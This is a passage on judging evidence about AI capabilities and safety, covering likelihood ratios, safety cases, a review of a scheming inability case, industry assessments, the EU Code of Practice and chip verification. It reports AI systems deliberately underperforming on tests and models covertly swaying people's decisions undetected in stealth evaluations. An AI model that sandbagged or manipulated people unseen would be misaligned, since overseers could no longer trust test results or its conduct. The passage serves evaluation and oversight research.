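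The possibility of deliberate underperformance limits how much a failed test can reveal. If an analyst was initially 75% confident that a system was capable, and a capable system had a 10% chance of deliberately underperforming throughout the test, a failure could not reduce the analyst's confidence below 23%, however hard the evaluators tried to elicit the capability.

Trials with people can be just as uninformative when they find no effect. The 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed a doubling about 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would have found no effect about 95% of the time. The ratio of 64% to 95% is about 0.67, so someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still have given a doubling a 40% probability after the trial. A lack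 of incident reports can have a ratio even closer to 1, since most incidents may go unreported.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The same observation can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. One sound success proves that a system can do a task, since it would be impossible otherwise. But the same success favors a 90% success rate over a 30% rate by a ratio of only 3. The table lists five kinds of claim and the evidence that can support or refute each.

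| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task at least sometimes | One sound success to which people did not supply the crucial part | Knowledge of the design that rules the task out; failures alone only make the claim less likely |
| It does the task reliably | Many attempts on a random sample of real tasks, with every failure counted | More failures than the claimed rate allows, under the conditions of use |
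| It cannot do the task, or succeeds less often than a stated threshold | A long run of failures by testers at least as able as the real users, with checks for deliberate underperformance | One sound success if the claim is that it never succeeds; otherwise, more successes than the threshold makes plausible |
| Its owner can use it at scale | A measured success rate and cost per attempt, together with enough chips and enough people to check the work | A limit on chips, money or staff that the owner cannot avoid by renting or hiring |
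| It is ready now | A recent trial with the actual crew, equipment and opposition, or successful real use | A missing part, such as an unfinished data centre or an untrained crew; a failed exercise |

Chip counts are better for refuting a claim about scale than for supporting one, since a developer with plenty of chips may still have a poor model. A high benchmark score is much weaker evidence of readiness than a trained crew. Evidence for one row does not necessarily support another. For example, the Zero Energy results are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that particular network, but not that it is ready to attack a company with a security team.

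### From having a capability to affecting an outcome

A system can have a capability that makes no difference to its users. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value*, propose a standard for deciding whether a new feature of an industrial planning system deserves credit for better results. It requires four linked observations:

- The capability is present in the system.
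- It has an opportunity to act.
- It changes the plan that people or machines carry out.
- The change affects an outcome that the organisation cares about.

They tested the standard by replaying past sales from three public retail datasets. In each period, the planning system forecast demand and placed an order using only the information available at the time, and the replay then revealed the actual demand. They could therefore run the same history with and without a given feature.

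One version of the system combined several forecasts and limited how far each order could move from the previous one. It had lower average costs than a simpler system on all three datasets, although the difference was not statistically clear on one. Almost all the saving came from combining forecasts, though an observer who saw only the lower costs might have credited both features. The limit came into use in only 16.9% of 681 comparisons and changed just 15 plans.

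Another feature, planning several periods ahead, did change the orders. It helped in several cases where deliveries took a long time, but raised costs by 7.6% on one dataset when capacity was tight. Xu and colleagues also checked a shortcut for predicting when a restriction would make no difference. In 19 of the 599 cases where it predicted no difference, the restricted system chose a different sequence of forecasting models, though this did not always change its orders. They conclude that shortcuts like this can help decide what to check first but cannot replace running the system.

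The standard assigns each feature a status. If the evidence is insufficient, imprecise or conflicting, the status is "Unresolved", and the organisation should collect more evidence, redesign the feature or postpone the decision. Marking a feature as unresolved is more useful than averaging conflicting results, because the feature may be good in one setting and harmful in another. When the researchers could identify the setting, they classed the feature as conditional. They did this for planning ahead, and recommended keeping the old method when capacity is tight.

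Other kinds of AI evidence often cover only the early steps of this chain. A contract for military software is at best evidence that the capability will be present. In the trial of AI scribes, doctors had the tool but used it in only about a third of visits, so it could not have helped in the rest.

The standard measures a capability's contribution, not the capability itself. A system that staff never use would receive no credit, even if it would succeed at every task they gave it. The tests also used past data with made-up cost weights, so they show that the four observations can diverge but not how often they do in working companies.

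### Stating the assumptions

Anyone who argues from test results to safety assumes a good deal about the tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They list three for tests of an existing model:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
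- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

They add seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. Three of these are that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones, that the gap between them will be long enough to notice, and that evaluators are tracking everything that improves a model, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.

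A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a list matters. Suppose each of the three assumptions about existing models has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, and a dangerous model would pass as safe if any of them failed. A dangerous model would then pass at least 27% of the time. After a clean result, the analyst who began with a 75% probability that the model was dangerous could lower that probability only to about 45%, even though each assumption was likely to hold.

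Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators should still run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are informative about the specific tasks tested. But they object to using those results as proof of safety. They also think regulators should stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability.

The demand for disclosure is easy to defend because it takes little effort to meet and gives critics something definite to check. The demand to stop development is more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so a developer could have to stop even if its tests found no danger. Whether this is right depends on how bad a mistake would be, who should bear the burden of proof, and the earlier dispute over whether tests can set an upper bound at all.

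### Safety cases that argue inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies. An inability case is a safety case based on the argument that a system could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards.

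*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a safety case could work for cyberattacks. The developer first claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks this claim into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps someone with no technical expertise find weaknesses in critical infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the scenario, and tests the model both alone and with people using it. The developer must justify each step, including with evidence that the test tasks resemble real attacks.

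The template starts with the scenarios that require the least skill, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves work, but a model with uneven abilities might fail at something an apprentice finds easy and still be useful to an expert.

A safety case records contrary evidence as a "defeater", a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The developer has to answer the defeater, narrow the claim or accept the remaining risk openly. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to watch for new kinds of attack after release and revise the case if they find any. A real incident can therefore overturn a favourable test result, provided someone notices the incident.

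Google DeepMind's published inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Part of the argument was that the model lacked either the stealth of the most skilled humans or enough awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months assessing the case. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

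The case included 11 tests of situational awareness. The reviewers counted these as about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the case and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against the case, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth.

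They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities the tests measured. The results only weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that Gemini lacked those abilities in actual use, because tools, stored memory or information in a prompt could supply what the model had lacked in the tests.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence. Safety engineers in other industries combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how the organisation works. For systems that could cause severe harm, they typically want to show a failure probability of about one in a billion. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

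*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that many defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own but matter less when a safety case also relies on oversight and other safeguards. This is true only to the extent that the safeguards would still work if the system were more capable than expected.

### Industry assessments

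The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three types of assessment that developers use, each more costly and realistic than the last. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think an attacker would need, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A threat simulation runs a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes, and often compares people who have the model with people who don't.

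When evidence is conflicting or borderline, developers generally move to a more realistic assessment. For example, a new ability that could help in a laboratory may justify deeper testing of a model even if its benchmark scores are low. Developers may also investigate an unexpectedly low score, since it may result from a faulty test or deliberate underperformance. A threat simulation can show that a model that does well on narrow questions is of little help in a realistic setting.

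This saves money on weak models and makes a missed danger less likely than a needless test. But each type of assessment can still miss dangers. Developers who repeatedly judge a model safe because it is only slightly better than the last one could overlook a large cumulative increase in capability. Bottleneck tests usually examine one model at a time, so they can miss an attacker who uses one model for ideas and another for practical details. Threat simulations are so expensive that they may have too few participants to detect a real effect, and the Frontier Model Forum itself urges caution about negative results.

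Developers can also act before they resolve the uncertainty. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was reasonable because the burden of unnecessary safeguards was small compared with the possible harm. Adding the safeguards was not itself evidence that the models could provide such help.

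### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* brings in more evidence from outside the test laboratory. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may also show this in other ways. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules, for instance by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

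ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists five parts of the risk analysis:

- tests of the model
- "model-independent information", meaning information that does not come from studying that particular model
- modelling of how the risk could lead to harm
- an estimate of the risk
- monitoring after the model is on the market

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable before it continues development or releases the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it.

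Monitoring after release provides evidence from real users and real conditions, which laboratory tests lack. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that companies should feed this evidence back into their analysis. If a later incident conflicts with a clean test, the company should therefore reopen its analysis, but it still judges how much weight each deserves. This gives the company discretion over a question in which it has a commercial interest.

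Independent evaluators provide some protection against this. The Code requires companies to use them unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, so faults in the benchmarks could also affect whether a model needs outside testing.

### Verifying agreements between countries

The methods above mostly rely on developers to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers countries that may have strong reasons to cheat. It discusses how inspectors could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not being used for a prohibited training run, and confirm that a country has submitted the right model for testing.

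They prefer to follow chips through the supply chain from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. Later, chips could help prove their location by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method requires better protection against tampering than chips have had.

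To check how a country uses its chips, inspectors could ask for a register of all the work the chips do. The inspectors would then rerun some of that work at a data centre both sides trust and compare the results with the register. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

To take another invented example, suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors cover 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours. If they verify 95% of the work, 12 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A prohibited run that needs 100 million could not have taken place at that site alone. But ten such sites would have 120 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the run if the country could spread the training across all ten. The inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps across sites, because a gap too small for a whole run could still hide part of one.

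Under this system, when a country's declaration conflicts with an inspection, the disputed hours stay in the unexplained total until the country accounts for them. The country therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas a company following the EU Code is the first to judge its own evidence. Whistleblowers and interviews don't depend on the chip records, so they are especially useful for checking for a forged register.

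A country could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Secure hardware could guard against this by running only code that both sides had approved and confirming that the tested model matched the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that most of the methods they discuss need years of development. Even perfect verification of chip use would not reveal what a model can do.

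### Numbers or expert narrative

Numerical judgements are easier to check than written opinions. If two experts disagree about the example at the start of this section, each can point to the ratio they would change and see what difference it makes. Numbers also make it harder to count dependent evidence twice, and over many predictions, others can see how often an expert was right. Unaided judgement has known faults. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of how people revise their opinions of an AI system, notes that people often use rules of thumb instead of Bayes' rule.

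One argument for narrative is that nobody has measured most of these ratios. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on acceptable risk because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver. The reviewers of DeepMind's case likewise gave no numbers, because their estimates would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". An expert can also describe a problem that no standard formula would include, such as nine tests that all check whether the model notices it must change a configuration file.

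The reviewers' experience supports combining a narrative with a comparison of hypotheses. They examined the evidence more closely when they asked how probable it would be under each hypothesis, though they did not find the resulting grades directly useful. They used the narrative to identify what the tests had in common and the comparison to see why that mattered. Verbal grades avoid false precision but are hard to combine, because two experts who both call the evidence "moderate" may have likelihood ratios of 2 and 10 in mind.

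Ranges are a better compromise when a decision depends on the answer. Suppose the experts in the worked example agree only that the starting probability is between 10% and 30%, and that the benchmark and the project have a combined ratio between 4 and 12. With the data centre's ratio still at 2, the probability that the system is capable is between 47% and 91%. If the system then fails a test that capable systems fail half the time, the range is 31% to 84%, and the experts could still reasonably disagree about whether it is more likely capable than not. If it instead fails a test that capable systems fail only 5% of the time, the range is 4% to 34%. All of them should think it is probably incapable, although a 34% chance may still be too high if the capability is dangerous. They would learn more by running the better test than by arguing further about the starting probability.
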